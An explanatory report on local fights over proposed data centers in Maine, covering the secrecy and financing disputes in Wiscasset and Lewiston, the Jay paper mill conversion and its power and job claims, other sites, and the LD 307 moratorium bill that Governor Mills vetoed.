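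Backup generators are usually diesel, and their exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides that can harm the lungs. Lewiston's developers planned to put theirs in a boiler house in the middle of the mill complex. The generators in Limestone would have been beside Mi'kmaq Nation land and a national wildlife refuge, although the developers said they wouldn't install any immediately. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, told Inside Climate News that the effects should be "pretty minimal" if generators ran only 20 to 40 hours a year. Ren was more concerned about places where many generators are close together or the grid is unreliable.

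Maine requires an air emissions license for such backup generators, and diesel ones must meet Tier 4, the strictest federal emissions standard. Lewiston's possible second phase would have affected air quality more than occasional backup use, because the developers were considering 20 to 24 MW of gas turbines as the data center's main power source, with the grid as backup. The turbines would have run downtown most of the time.

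## Why did Wiscasset and Lewiston turn their data centers down?

Lewiston's city council voted 7-0 against a $300 million data center on December 16, 2025, six days after the public first saw the plan. Councilors objected mostly to the rushed process and to unanswered questions about the deal. In Wiscasset, after weeks of protest over a nondisclosure agreement, the selectboard, the town's elected governing body, stopped considering proposals for the land a developer wanted on November 4, 2025. The developer never submitted a proposal, and the board never voted on a data center.

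### Wiscasset's housing land

The Wiscasset site is about 300 acres of mostly wooded, town-owned land on Old Ferry Road, beside the former Maine Yankee nuclear plant. In 2024 the town planned to put housing there, and its economic development director, Aaron Chrostowsky, proposed a "Great American Neighborhood" of affordable and market-rate homes. On November 5, 2024, Lincoln County awarded the town $240,000 in federal pandemic relief money to study the idea. The town had 110 homes in mind, and the county needed nearly 900 additional affordable homes, according to The Maine Monitor.

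Two days after the award, Fred Robinson emailed Chrostowsky. Robinson was then at BayWa r.e., a renewable energy company, and had a family house in nearby Boothbay. He suggested building AI data centers at Mason Station, a former power plant site in Wiscasset, and the talks later turned to Old Ferry Road.

In February 2025, Chrostowsky told a county planning employee that he would use the housing grant to study a data center. The employee warned him about misusing federal money, and he asked the employee not to tell anyone, according to a county memo obtained by the Daily Yonder. The employee reported the conversation anyway. Chrostowsky later said that the town had explained its dilemma to the county.

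The Press Herald reported that the data center would have taken all 200 acres of developable land. Chrostowsky said he had asked whether homes could go next door, but the developer "kept on saying they needed more land". On May 29, 2025, the county wrote that it was withdrawing the grant. In September the town asked to use the money for housing on another site, but the county refused and gave the $240,000 to two neighboring towns in March 2026.

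Wiscasset lost a housing grant over a data center that nobody had formally proposed. Selectboard member Sarah Whitfield later said the board had never discussed using the money for anything but its original purpose unless the county changed the terms. That may well be true, since the county memo describes a conversation with one staff member rather than with the board.

### What the town's staff and lawyer thought

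The papers the town released when the NDA expired in August 2026 show that officials had serious doubts about the data center months before residents heard of it.

In May 2025, Chrostowsky sent Robinson a list of skeptical questions, the Boothbay Register reported. He asked who would pay for new transmission lines, and whether ratepayers would. He also asked for studies of the power supply and the fiber-optic network, and for separate values for the land, buildings and equipment so that the town could work out a tax deal. Robinson promised the data center would pay for any upgrades, but couldn't yet estimate its value.

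Robinson wanted exclusive rights to the site while he studied it. Chrostowsky pointed out that a one-year deal would take the land off a strong property market. If Robinson then withdrew, the town would have lost a year as well as the grant. Chrostowsky asked whether Robinson would pay for the planning work that the grant was supposed to cover. Robinson called this "challenging" and didn't agree.

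On June 5, the town's lawyer, Todd Griset, advised against giving BayWa an option on the land unless it paid the town $240,000 plus the value of any other opportunities the town would miss. Griset noted that the company hadn't shown it could finance the project and hadn't made binding commitments to hire locally, pay taxes or fund infrastructure. He said that if BayWa wouldn't pay, the town should consider whether the proposal was viable.

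At a public meeting that October, resident Kim Dolce urged town officials to "do the research". The officials had already done much of it, and most of their findings supported the critics.

### The NDA and the protests

Town manager Dennis Simmons signed the NDA on August 19, 2025, with Boundless Power LLC of Manhattan Beach, California, where Robinson was now managing partner. The agreement barred each side from disclosing information about the other without written consent, according to the Boothbay Register's *Is that all there is?*. Chrostowsky said the town signed it to see the developer's financial information. The town may have been trying to fill the gaps that Griset had identified in June.

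A presentation dated the same day promised 1,700 to 2,300 temporary construction jobs and 100 to 200 permanent ones.

In May, Chrostowsky had told Robinson that the town must consult the public before signing an exclusivity agreement, and Robinson had agreed. The NDA was a different kind of contract, so signing it didn't break that promise. But when residents learned about the $5 billion plan in September, the NDA prevented officials from telling them who was behind it or how much electricity and water it would use.

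In a statement that month, which appears in Wiscasset Newspaper's *Wiscasset selectboard*, the selectboard called the data center a potential "game-changer" that could bring in about as much tax revenue as Maine Yankee once had, and promised that voters would make any final decision. The board also described the plan as an idea in its earliest stages, which was fair. But it said a site assessor had "recently" contacted the town, when Robinson's first email was more than ten months old.

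Residents formed a group called Protect Wiscasset. One of its founders, retired professor Richard Davis, lived about a mile and a half from the site. Slingshot, a New England environmental health group, helped people organize in Wiscasset and Lewiston, according to The Good Men Project. Jim Stewart, another member of Protect Wiscasset, told the Daily Yonder that the group was especially bothered that the town gave no answers while the project seemed to have "a great deal of momentum".

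The data center was the only subject anyone raised during public comment at the selectboard's October 21 meeting, although it wasn't on the agenda. Wiscasset Newspaper's *Comments continue over potential data center* reports that Regina Martin-Cronk, who had ridden her horses on the land for ten years, said her children might not come back after college if the data center was there. Davis was worried about property values. Patrick Sandefur thought higher electricity bills might cancel out the benefit to the town's tax base.

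People in neighboring towns would have lived with the noise and traffic without getting the tax revenue. Westport Island's select board voted 2-0 to spend $1,000 on an environmental consultant and filed its own records request, according to The Lincoln County News' *Westport Island Retains Environmental Consultant*.

On November 4, Wiscasset's selectboard voted 5-0 to pause all proposals for land the town had acquired through unpaid taxes, which included Old Ferry Road. According to Wiscasset Newspaper's *Pause proposed*, the staff's reasons were that the properties had unresolved legal and environmental problems and that the town had no process for comparing offers. Besides the data center proposal, the town had a request from a turbine company that wanted to buy other town land for a research campus. But Wiscasset Newspaper's *Board nods proposal pause, 5-0* quotes Whitfield telling residents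 that the pause answered many of their concerns about process.

Robinson has since told the newspaper that his inquiry is over. Chrostowsky said in August 2026 that, because of public concerns, he didn't expect a data center ever to be built there. Those concerns probably explain why the talks stopped when they did. The project might have failed later anyway, since it needed an average of 856 MW and nobody had shown that the power lines could carry it.

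### Lewiston's empty mill

On June 5, 2025, the same day Griset sent Wiscasset his warning, Lewiston's city administrator, Bryan Kaenrath, signed a nonbinding letter of intent to explore new energy infrastructure for Bates Mill No. 3. The four-story building is part of a downtown mill complex that dates to 1870. TD Bank once had a call center there with more than 1,000 employees, but it left during the pandemic.

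The building's owner, Lewiston native Bill Johnson, spent most of 2024 looking for another use for it. The search was hard because, according to a staff memo in the Lewiston City Council agenda packet, hardly anyone wanted the space for offices or shops, and the mill was too wide and dark for apartments. It suited a data center well because servers don't need windows. CMP also reported plenty of spare electrical capacity in the area.

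Johnson partnered with MillCompute LLC. It planned a 24 MW data center on two floors, with offices, classrooms or workforce training on the other two if affordable. City staff estimated that the data center would employ up to 30 people.

Kaenrath supported the project, and so did economic development director Nate Libby, who called it "a win-win for all parties".

### What the city would have given and received

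The biggest concession was a tax rebate. Under tax increment financing, a city sets aside the new property tax that a development generates and spends it on a chosen purpose. Lewiston would have returned 90 percent of it to MillCompute for the first ten years and 85 percent for the next ten, to help with the company's electricity costs. The usual rebate was 75 percent, according to The Maine Monitor.

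The table uses the annual figures in Libby's memo. Maine exempts most business equipment from property tax and repays cities half of the revenue they lose, which explains the last row.

| | Each year, years 1–10 | Each year, years 11–20 | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to MillCompute | $3.0 million | $2.8 million | $58.3 million |
| Kept by the city | $333,000 | $500,000 | $8.3 million |
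| Paid to the city by the state | $465,000 | $465,000 | $9.3 million |

City staff put the net split over the first ten years at 79 percent for the developer and 21 percent for the city. The city's share includes the state's payment, and over 20 years the state would have provided more than half of what the city received.

The rebate in the first decade comes to about $100,000 a year for each of 30 jobs. But it would have come out of taxes on the data center itself, so Lewiston wouldn't have had to find the money elsewhere. For a city with an empty mill and no other serious offer, $798,000 a year would have been a real gain.

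MillCompute would also have rented part of the city's boiler house for $1 a year. For 20 years, nobody else could have developed a data center in city-controlled buildings at the complex without MillCompute's consent. Those exclusive rights would have covered up to 125 MW, about five times the size of the first phase.

In return, the company promised to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to build the first 24 MW. Most of its obligations would have started only after it raised $150 million and obtained a power connection. If it broke the agreement, the city could have recovered money only from the data center and its assets, and couldn't have asked the people behind the company for personal guarantees.

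The city also had some protection. It could have backed out if the project didn't promise a substantial benefit over 20 years, and the exclusive rights would have ended if construction hadn't started by the end of 2026. The rebate needed a separate agreement and public notice. A yes vote would therefore have left a lot to negotiate, though few residents were likely to work that out from 19 pages of details in under a week.

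### Six days in December

Lewiston's councilors first heard about the idea in a closed session in the spring of 2025. MillCompute gave the city a concrete proposal in September, but councilors told The Maine Monitor that they didn't see the details until November. They held two more closed meetings before the city published the plan on December 10, six days before the vote.

Lewiston councilor Scott Harriman received more than 100 emails and phone calls about the city's proposed AI data center, and only one was in favor. But he estimated that only about half of roughly 110 emails came from Lewiston residents (Fetherston, 2025, *Lewiston City Council Kills AI Data Center Deal After Public Revolt*).

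The Lewiston council chamber was so full on December 16 that several dozen people had to listen from the hallway. All seven councilors announced their opposition before public comment began, according to Mainebiz's *Lewiston says ‘no’ to proposed AI data and technology center*. Fifteen residents then spoke against the project, and nobody from the development team spoke.

Many speakers focused on money. Kyle Metivier, who works in AI and said he believes in it, told the developers that they didn't have a business plan but "a GoFundMe you're asking residents to contribute to", the Sun Journal reported. Others wanted to know who would profit and why the city should trust a company with no track record. MillCompute said on its website that a team of Mainers led the business, but named none of them.

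Jae Zimmermann, a local teacher, thought the city needed the building for a middle school or a day care center. "The downtown should be for people, not machines," she said. Luke Jensen, a former city councilor, argued that supporting small businesses would do more for Lewiston than tax rebates for a big one, according to the Bangor Daily News (2025).

The councilors gave milder reasons. Joshua Nagine told the meeting that the proposal was good but the process was "flawed", The Maine Monitor reported. Council president David Chittim called residents' fears about water from Lake Auburn unfounded, and thought the project could have been great without its tight deadline. Tim Gallant liked the idea at first but wasn't satisfied with the answers to his questions.

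The deadline came partly from Johnson, who needed a tenant quickly because he could no longer afford the building's taxes, maintenance and loans. Lenders have since taken over the building.

### Which objections did the most?

Residents of the two towns had similar complaints, but the details were different.

| Objection | Wiscasset | Lewiston |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | One-year NDA and an unnamed developer | Closed meetings and six days' notice |
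| Public money | Loss of a $240,000 housing grant | Tax rebate of about $3 million a year |
| Place | Wooded town land by a tidal river | Historic mill in the middle of downtown |
| Jobs | 100 to 200 promised | About 30, in a building that once had over 1,000 |
| Power and water | Higher bills and an unknown demand for water | Higher bills and harm to the lake, river and air |

Secrecy mattered most in Wiscasset. The selectboard responded to the protests by promising an open process, which would have made little sense if residents had been angry mainly about electricity. Location came second, since many opponents lived nearby or used the land. The number of jobs was hardly an issue. The town's staff worried a great deal about electricity, but residents could make little use of that argument because they didn't have the figures.

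In Lewiston, the lack of time mattered most, followed by the tax rebate, which was much harder to defend because of the small number of jobs. Residents talked a lot about power and water, but those concerns seem to have influenced the council less, given what Chittim said about the lake and what CMP said about its spare capacity.

It is less clear whether Lewiston would have approved the data center if residents had had more time. Kaenrath thought four to six public meetings might have changed the outcome. But Harriman and Gallant both said the project looked worse the more they learned about it, which suggests a longer review could have ended in the same vote.

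Kaenrath put the responsibility for those meetings on the developer, but the city shares some of it. The city had a concrete proposal for almost three months before the vote and could have organized a meeting itself.

### Why officials agree to keep quiet

Confidentiality is common in deals like these. A developer who names a site too early may tip off competitors or push up the price of nearby land. In Lewiston, the developer asked for confidentiality for competitive reasons, and Kaenrath said the way the city handled the proposal was typical of development projects. The draft agreement would have required both sides to approve any public announcement, except for disclosures required by Maine's public records law.

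Sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found NDAs in at least 25 of the 31 data center projects they surveyed in Virginia, where Bonds works, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, told the reporter that NDAs make companies willing to share more with officials and include more of them in the talks. Chrostowsky gave much the same reason for signing one in Wiscasset.

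Wes Cummins, who runs the data center developer Applied Digital, admitted that an NDA "just feels sneaky to people" but cited securities law as a reason to use one. His company's shares trade publicly, so an official who knows about an unannounced project could break insider trading rules without realizing it. This is a good reason for some NDAs, but it probably applied less to Boundless Power, a private company, unless Boundless had a publicly traded partner or customer in mind.

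Critics reply that secrecy gives developers an advantage. A company negotiating with several towns at once knows what each has offered, while the towns can't compare their offers. Residents often find out too late to change much.

Officials in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, attracted a $10 billion data center without signing any NDAs. They posted the power and water agreements, land appraisals and final contract online. Parish president Kenny Havard thought an NDA made sense only when a company had to share proprietary information, and that land sales and tax incentives should be public. Openness didn't remove opposition, since residents still worry about water, noise and tax breaks, but it let them know what the deal involves.

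Havard's distinction would have helped in Wiscasset. The town could have kept the developer's finances confidential while publishing how much electricity the data center needed and its own doubts about the power lines. Learning of those doubts might have calmed people down. Instead, the NDA made cautious officials look as if they were hiding a deal.

The NDA was still causing trouble almost a year later. According to Wiscasset Newspaper's *Simmons*, an article about a July 2026 meeting, new selectboard member Heather Jones said she didn't intend to be bound by the agreement, which others had signed before her election. The chair, Alissa Eason, replied that she would then receive no information.

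Whitfield said at the same meeting that there had been no secret negotiations and that the board had met with the developer only once, with no proposal and no decisions. The released emails don't contradict this account of the board's dealings, but they show that town staff had been discussing terms with Robinson for months. Chrostowsky has since said that he struggles with the decision to sign the NDA.

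Some residents wanted a data center. Ed Polewarczyk told the selectboard in August 2026 that one would greatly reduce property taxes for people who were "struggling to make ends meet", according to Wiscasset Newspaper's *Board gets thanks for eying data center temp ban*. This was a serious argument because people in Wiscasset remember how much Maine Yankee once contributed. But without a proposal, nobody could say how much of the new tax revenue the town would have kept after any rebate.

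### Opposition in the rest of the country

The two Maine projects were among the earlier ones defeated by a local opposition movement that grew quickly in 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, a record for one quarter, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI company 10a Labs. Its latest count, for April to June, is 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch also identified 843 opposition groups, in every state except Hawaii.

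More recent figures cover only canceled projects. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, found that community opposition stopped 16 data centers between July and September 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Relae also identified a lack of transparency as a growing concern.

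Relae valued those 16 projects at $64 billion, an average of $4 billion each. Wiscasset's $5 billion plan was about that size. Lewiston's plan was less than a tenth the size of Wiscasset's, but residents opposed it just as strongly.

Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a much higher estimate of about $130 billion for the same three months, and at least $260 billion for the year through September. The estimate may be higher because Heatmap, a climate news outlet, finds more projects by surveying local officials and searching regulatory filings and local news. Heatmap thinks its total is still too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. By Heatmap's count, about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled.

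It is hard to tell from any of these counts why a project failed. A tracker could reasonably list Wiscasset as $5 billion lost to local opposition, but the developer had no land, no completed grid study and no firm estimate of what the data center would cost. The national totals probably include other projects that were just as unlikely to go ahead.

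## What was planned in Jay, Sanford and Limestone, and who supported it?

Developers wanted to put an 82 MW data center in a closed paper mill in Jay, a data center with its own power plant in Sanford, and one that could grow to 50 MW on a former air base in Limestone. Local officials strongly backed the Jay project, but it lost its operator in June 2026, and the developer was applying for new permits in November. The Sanford and Limestone projects apparently hadn't been canceled by December, though their developers don't seem to have announced opening dates.

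### The mill in Jay

The Androscoggin Mill opened in 1965 and once employed more than a thousand people, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026). In 2020 its digester, a pressurized tank that cooks wood chips into pulp, exploded. The owner, Pixelle Specialty Solutions, brought in pulp from elsewhere for a while but stopped making paper in March 2023. At the time, the mill accounted for about 22 percent of Jay's tax base, according to an estimate in Governor Mills's veto announcement.

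A group called JGT2 Redevelopment bought the site that December. The property had about 1,000 acres and 1.4 million square feet of buildings, according to The Boulos Company's *Androscoggin Mill in Jay Maine Undergoes Transformation* (2024). Tony McDonald, a partner in JGT2, also works for Boulos, a real estate firm.

The first big plan for the site was a factory making oriented strand board, a wood panel used in construction. Mills announced it at the mill, and the Maine Governor's Office promised about 125 jobs in *Governor Mills Announces Plans for Construction of Manufacturing Facility*. McDonald later said federal tariffs had undermined the factory's financing.

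JGT2 turned to a data center instead. Sentinel Data Centers of New York agreed to occupy a million square feet on two floors of the mill and rent space to many customers, an arrangement called colocation. The $550 million price covered only the real estate, and the computers could have cost more than that. McDonald expected to hand over the building at the end of 2026 and expected Sentinel to open early in 2028, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle*.

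Mills wrote in April 2026 that Jay had worked on the data center for two years. That seems too long, because two years earlier the plan was still the wood panel factory. The Town of Jay's *Selectboard Minutes* (2026) show that McDonald told the board on March 23 that the factory had been canceled and apologized for not keeping members informed of the changes.

McDonald also told the board that the data center was "a small language model", but the term refers to a type of AI program. He seems to have meant that the center would house many small computer systems instead of one enormous one. He stressed that not all data centers run AI, but customers renting space in Jay could presumably have used it for AI.

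### Permits old and new

Mills saw the project's several existing permits as a point in its favor. JGT2 had applied to the Maine Department of Environmental Protection to take over the mill's site, wastewater, air and solid waste licenses. McDonald said the PUC had also approved using hydropower at the site.

The town didn't have to approve the data center because it would go into an existing industrial building, which required no zoning change or planning board vote. JGT2 therefore avoided the kind of council vote that ended the Lewiston project, but residents would have no local permit hearing where they could question the developers.

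JGT2 apparently needed more than the spring permits for the plan it revived in November. According to *Sentinel*, a page in Baxtel's industry database, the company applied for an amendment to its site permit and an air emissions license.

### Would reusing the mill have spared ratepayers?

Reusing the mill's electrical connection would probably have avoided the cost of building a new one. McDonald said CMP had assured JGT2 that the existing equipment could handle the project. "We would need no changes to the grid," he told the select board, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board approves town meeting warrant, backs data center plan*.

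The connection doesn't determine where the electricity would come from, and the stated source kept changing. After Sentinel left, McDonald described the power supply again to Bruns for *Shutdown 2.0*, a business magazine article.

| When | Power sources described | Account |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 200 MW from the grid, 150 MW of gas turbines, 25 MW of hydropower and perhaps 75 MW of solar | The Boulos Company |
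| Mid-March 2026 | The site's own energy, with 150 MW of solar replacing gas | Bangor Daily News |
| March 23, 2026 | Up to 150 MW of solar, with at most 25 MW from CMP on cloudy days | The Maine Monitor |
| After Sentinel left in June 2026 | CMP's substation, with 82 MW available and 200 to 220 MW possible later | Bruns |

The Sun Journal reported the 82 MW as the project's initial demand, but The Maine Monitor, covering the same meeting, reported it as the supply CMP already had in Jay. Both could be right if Sentinel planned to use all of that supply.

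The promise to draw no more than 25 MW from CMP is hard to believe. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so an 82 MW data center at full load would need another 57 MW from other sources. The four hydroelectric stations that serve the mill could supply about 25 MW when the river is high enough. Gas turbines could provide the remaining 32 MW, but the plan was to replace the turbines with solar.

Solar wouldn't cover the project's needs over a whole year either. Panels in New England typically average roughly a sixth of their maximum output, so 150 MW of them would average about 25 MW. The data center would average about 66 MW if it ran at 80 percent of its maximum.

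The panels were also years away. Walden Renewables, a Portland company, was negotiating to lease land at the mill for a solar farm of up to 150 MW, apparently the one McDonald had in mind. In The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board weighs solar farm plan* (2026), the company's head of development called the project "in the very early stages". The Sun Journal reported that permitting, land purchases and design would take years, so the data center would probably have opened before the solar farm.

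In 2024 JGT2's energy company chose to run the site's gas turbines for the grid at times of high demand. If the data center used the turbines, or if solar panels replaced them, New England would lose up to 150 MW of generating capacity that can start quickly on a hot evening. The hydropower could also serve other customers if the data center didn't use it.

McDonald also argued that the project could slightly lower electricity rates by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more sales. That can happen only to the extent that the data center buys its power through CMP, because a site that supplied most of its own electricity would pay much less toward CMP's wires.

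The developer had a good case on wires but a weak one on power supply. One project of this size would probably have had a small effect on New England's prices, but Mills went beyond the evidence when she wrote that reusing the mill would avoid the impacts the bill was meant to prevent, including those on ratepayers. A growth plan of 200 MW or more would also have needed a separate review by the regional grid operator.

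The water claim is better supported. McDonald expected to take about 300,000 gallons a day from the Androscoggin River to replace water lost to evaporation, less than 1 percent of the 35 to 45 million he said the mill had used. His 300,000-gallon estimate is within the range federal researchers give for a data center this size.

### Were the job figures realistic?

McDonald promised 800 to 1,000 construction jobs and 125 to 150 permanent ones. Mills used a more cautious figure of at least 100 permanent jobs. Other proposals in Maine provide a rough check on these numbers.

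| Project | Power | Permanent jobs promised | Jobs per 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay | 82 MW | 100 to 150 | 12 to 18 |
| Lewiston | 24 MW | Up to 30 | Up to 13 |
| Millinocket | 60 MW | Up to 30 | Up to 5 |
| Wiscasset | 856 MW on average | 100 to 200 | 1 to 2 |

Jay would have had about 100 permanent jobs at Lewiston's ratio and about 40 at Millinocket's. Mills's figure matches the higher estimate, and McDonald's exceeds it. None of these data centers opened, so the table compares only promised figures.

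Alexander Hubbard of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told the Maine Data Center Advisory Council in August that existing data centers provide few jobs per megawatt compared with other industries. He said colocation sites bring far less growth in computing jobs than the largest cloud and AI sites do. Jay's tenants might have sent some staff of their own, but a permanent workforce of 150 looks optimistic.

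The jobs would probably have paid well. Median pay in Maine for the trades data centers rely on, such as electricians and cooling technicians, ranges from about $61,000 to $115,000, compared with about $51,000 for all occupations. McDonald expected more than 80 percent of the workers to come from western Maine. That would have depended on training them, since Hubbard found that regions without established training programs had brought in workers from elsewhere.

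Most of the construction jobs would have been temporary. Under McDonald's schedule, Sentinel would have developed the site in 2027 and opened it in early 2028, so much of the work would have lasted about a year.

Counties that get their first large data center seem to gain jobs overall. Hubbard cited a Brookings Institution study of 770 facilities that found county employment rose 4 to 5 percent over five or six years, including jobs at other businesses. It also found that simpler methods of estimating the effect overstated it about threefold.

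### Taxes were the better argument

Jay's town manager, Shiloh LaFreniere, estimated that the data center would pay more than $6 million a year in property tax on its $550 million value. JGT2 wasn't asking for special tax breaks, unlike the developers in Lewiston.

Taxes on equipment could have added much more, because LD 713, a separate law Mills signed on April 23, excludes new data centers from Maine's property tax exemption for business equipment. McDonald said taxable equipment is typically worth 1.5 to 2 times what a data center costs to build. If that ratio applied to the full $550 million, Jay could have collected another $9 million to $12 million a year at the same tax rate. Computers lose value quickly, though operators usually replace them every three to five years.

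That law improved the deal for Jay but made the project more expensive for whoever owned the computers. It may have helped make the deal less attractive, but Sentinel hasn't publicly explained why it left.

Jay wouldn't have kept the whole gain in tax revenue. Maine's school funding formula treats higher property values as a greater ability to pay, so the state would have expected the town to cover more of its school costs. Shari Ouellette, who chaired the regional school board, still thought the extra revenue would help the schools.

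Hubbard cites Quincy, Washington, a town of about 8,000, as an example of what a small town can gain from data centers. Seven data centers pay 57 percent of local taxes there, and the town has used the money for a $65 million high school, a hospital and a library. Its poverty rate fell from 29 to 13 percent over two decades, though the data centers were not the only change in that time. The figures come from Microsoft, which has an interest in making Quincy look good. Jay also had only one proposal. But Jay had lost a fifth of its tax base, so even a fraction of Quincy's revenue would have mattered more to the town than the number of jobs.

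### Who supported the Jay project, and who had doubts?

Jay's select board voted 4-0 on March 23 to have LaFreniere work with JGT2 on a letter of support. Gary McGrane abstained because he wanted to learn more first. Other local backers included the regional chamber of commerce and Franklin County commissioners Jeff Gilbert, Tom Saviello and Tom Skolfield. Leaders of an electricians' union also favored the project.

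John Benedetto of neighboring Livermore Falls, who had proposed an economic development plan for the area, told the Sun Journal that a "properly sized data center" could bring tax revenue and technical jobs without the truck traffic of heavy industry. He thought the problems elsewhere were "failures of process and communication".

McDonald helped organize the support. The day after the legislature passed LD 307 without an exemption for Jay, he asked LaFreniere for more letters that would give Mills "cover" for a veto, according to emails obtained by the Bangor Daily News. A spokesman for Mills said asking for local views on a bill was standard practice. The support was still genuine, since the select board had backed the project three weeks earlier, but the board voted on the night of McDonald's presentation and relied heavily on his figures.

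Local doubts were milder. McGrane said he was pleased with the veto because "it buys us time", a reason that falls short of endorsing the data center. Ouellette wanted new businesses in town but thought residents should carefully consider the problems a data center would bring. LaFreniere said the town was hearing both positive and negative comments.

The open opposition that summer was to solar panels. Residents filled a select board meeting on August 10 to question an 800-to-900-acre solar farm, and two speakers suggested a moratorium on solar development, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board hears opposition*. If the farm was meant to power the data center, residents were resisting a part of the project that the developer had used to reassure them.

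Critics from elsewhere in Maine were more direct. Seth Berry, a former legislator who runs the ratepayer group Our Power, told the Bangor Daily News that there was "nothing that you could take to the bank". Representative Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, who grew up near Jay in New Sharon, said she had never seen evidence for the promised jobs and called the benefits "overstated at best", according to Maine Morning Star's *Jay data center on hold indefinitely as company backs out* (2026).

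### Sentinel leaves and the plan returns

Sentinel pulled out in June, about seven weeks after the veto. LaFreniere told New England Public Media (2026) that the project was on hold while JGT2 talked to other interested parties. McDonald blamed data center opponents for scaring off the customers Sentinel hoped to sign up for 2028, who worried that the project might be delayed or stopped.

That explanation is plausible, because a customer who needs computing power by a certain date has little reason to wait for a political fight to end. It also shows that the deal was unfinished, since Sentinel was still looking for customers to pay for the project Mills had described as "under contract".

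JGT2 submitted its new permit applications on November 9. Valigra (2026) described the project as an AI data center in *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*, although McDonald had said throughout the spring that it was different from the AI sites people feared. It wasn't clear whether Sentinel had returned. Baxtel announced a revival "With Sentinel" in a headline but still listed Sentinel's project as withdrawn.

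The next day, Governor-elect Hannah Pingree said Jay shouldn't be a "testing ground" for data centers (Valigra, 2026). Pingree had said during the campaign that she would have signed LD 307, so JGT2 could no longer count on a sympathetic governor after January.

JGT2 scheduled an open house for December 10 to answer questions, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board updated on plans for three large-scale projects*. In early December, the project had a building and pending permit applications but no publicly confirmed operator.

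### Sanford's campus

The public learned about Sanford's project in February 2026, when Senator Matt Harrington, a Sanford Republican, said LD 307 would kill it. The developer, Randy Gibbs, planned a technical and industrial campus with a data center and its own power generation. The Bangor Daily News put the cost at $300 million.

The project's size in megawatts never became clear. Harrington's warning implies at least 20 MW, since the moratorium would not have stopped a smaller data center. The price doesn't narrow the range much, because Lewiston's 24 MW project and Millinocket's 60 MW project were also priced at $300 million.

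Harrington called the project "a massive investment in Maine" and said it could use clean energy, according to the Sun Journal. The superintendent of Sanford's water district was happy to sell water to the project. But some residents complained that they had too little information about its effects on the environment and the community, as people had in Wiscasset and Lewiston.

Some lawmakers also changed their minds as they learned more. Representative Christopher Kessler, a South Portland Democrat, said he had wanted to give the project "a fair shake" but grew more concerned. Gibbs declined to comment.

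The project still appeared to be only a proposal in December 2026, with no construction start announced.

### Limestone's smaller start

LiquidCool's data center at the former Loring Air Force Base would start at 2 MW and might grow to 50 MW. Sachs said LD 307 was meant to address future growth without impeding projects already well underway, and gave this one as an example.

She was right about the first 2 MW, but her claim about the expansion was weaker, since any new permit needed to go above 20 MW would have had to wait until November 2027. The Bangor Daily News reported in March that the bill could threaten the project, and Republicans on the energy committee supported a version that might have protected it.

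Sachs's reasoning could also apply to Jay. Crews had already torn down 425,000 square feet of old buildings, and JGT2 had a contract with an operator, so supporters could fairly say their project was underway too. Jay's problem was that it planned to start at 82 MW, whereas Limestone could open a small site and decide about the rest later.

Starting small limits the risk of stranded assets but doesn't remove it, as Public Advocate Heather Sanborn pointed out to The Maine Monitor in December 2025.

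The project was still in the works in April 2026, according to The County. It doesn't appear to have announced an opening by December.

### Millinocket and Houlton

Nautilus Data Technologies announced a 60 MW data center at Millinocket's former paper mill in 2021 and planned to open it by the end of 2022, but it never opened. In April 2025, the Bangor Daily News reported that the company wanted an AI customer but couldn't get one because the site couldn't supply enough power. Nautilus had stopped work the year before without announcing it.

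Steve Sanders, who directed the mill's redevelopment, said it became clear soon after the deal that the data center wasn't the best partner. Millinocket had other prospective employers, whereas Jay's plans for a wood panel factory had fallen through and the town was trying to replace a large part of its tax base.

McDonald told Bruns that most of Maine's old mills depend mainly on hydropower, which isn't reliable enough for data center investors. That fits Millinocket's experience and suggests that Jay's large grid connection was unusual. If so, data centers are unlikely to revive many of the state's other mill towns.

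The developer who had considered a 50 to 200 MW data center near Houlton had dropped the idea by April 2026. The County attributed the decision to both the pending moratorium and the area's weak infrastructure. The moratorium may have made the decision easier, but the developer would have had a power problem even without it.

The local development agency still wanted to attract data centers and had started an initiative to make the region a hub for the largest ones, citing the cool climate, available land and "reliable and low-cost electricity". It is hard to convince developers of the last point after one left because the area couldn't supply enough power in time.

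## How did a bill for a study council become a moratorium in ten weeks, and why did it fail?

LD 307 became a moratorium because the energy committee added a ban within three weeks of the bill's only public hearing, and Democrats had enough votes to pass it in both chambers. It failed because Governor Mills, who supported a moratorium, wanted an exemption for the Jay data center and the legislature refused to add one. She vetoed the bill, and the House fell 20 votes short of overriding the veto.

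### From placeholder to moratorium

Sachs's bill reached the House on January 30, 2025, as "An Act Regarding Energy, Utilities and Technology", a title broad enough to cover almost anything the energy committee might want to do. Lawmakers carried it over twice that year, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *ME LD307* (2026).

By the hearing on February 5, 2026, the bill had become a proposal for a council to study AI data centers. Sachs told the committee that the council would neither speed up development nor discourage it. She pointed out that local officials are often the first to hear from developers and may lack the technical resources to judge a large project.

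The idea of a moratorium came up the same day. Shapiro, testifying for the Natural Resources Council of Maine, suggested that the committee consider one for projects above a certain size until the state had protections in place, noting that nobody was proposing large AI data centers in Maine at the time. This was nearly true, because the Lewiston and Wiscasset projects were dead and the one in Limestone would start small.

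By February 23, the draft included a moratorium on data centers of 20 MW or more until July 2028, according to the *Weekly Advocacy Update* (2026), a newsletter on bills affecting business. The newsletter objected that a ban would signal, before anyone thoroughly understood the effects of data centers, that Maine didn't welcome them. It also called for more business representatives on the council.

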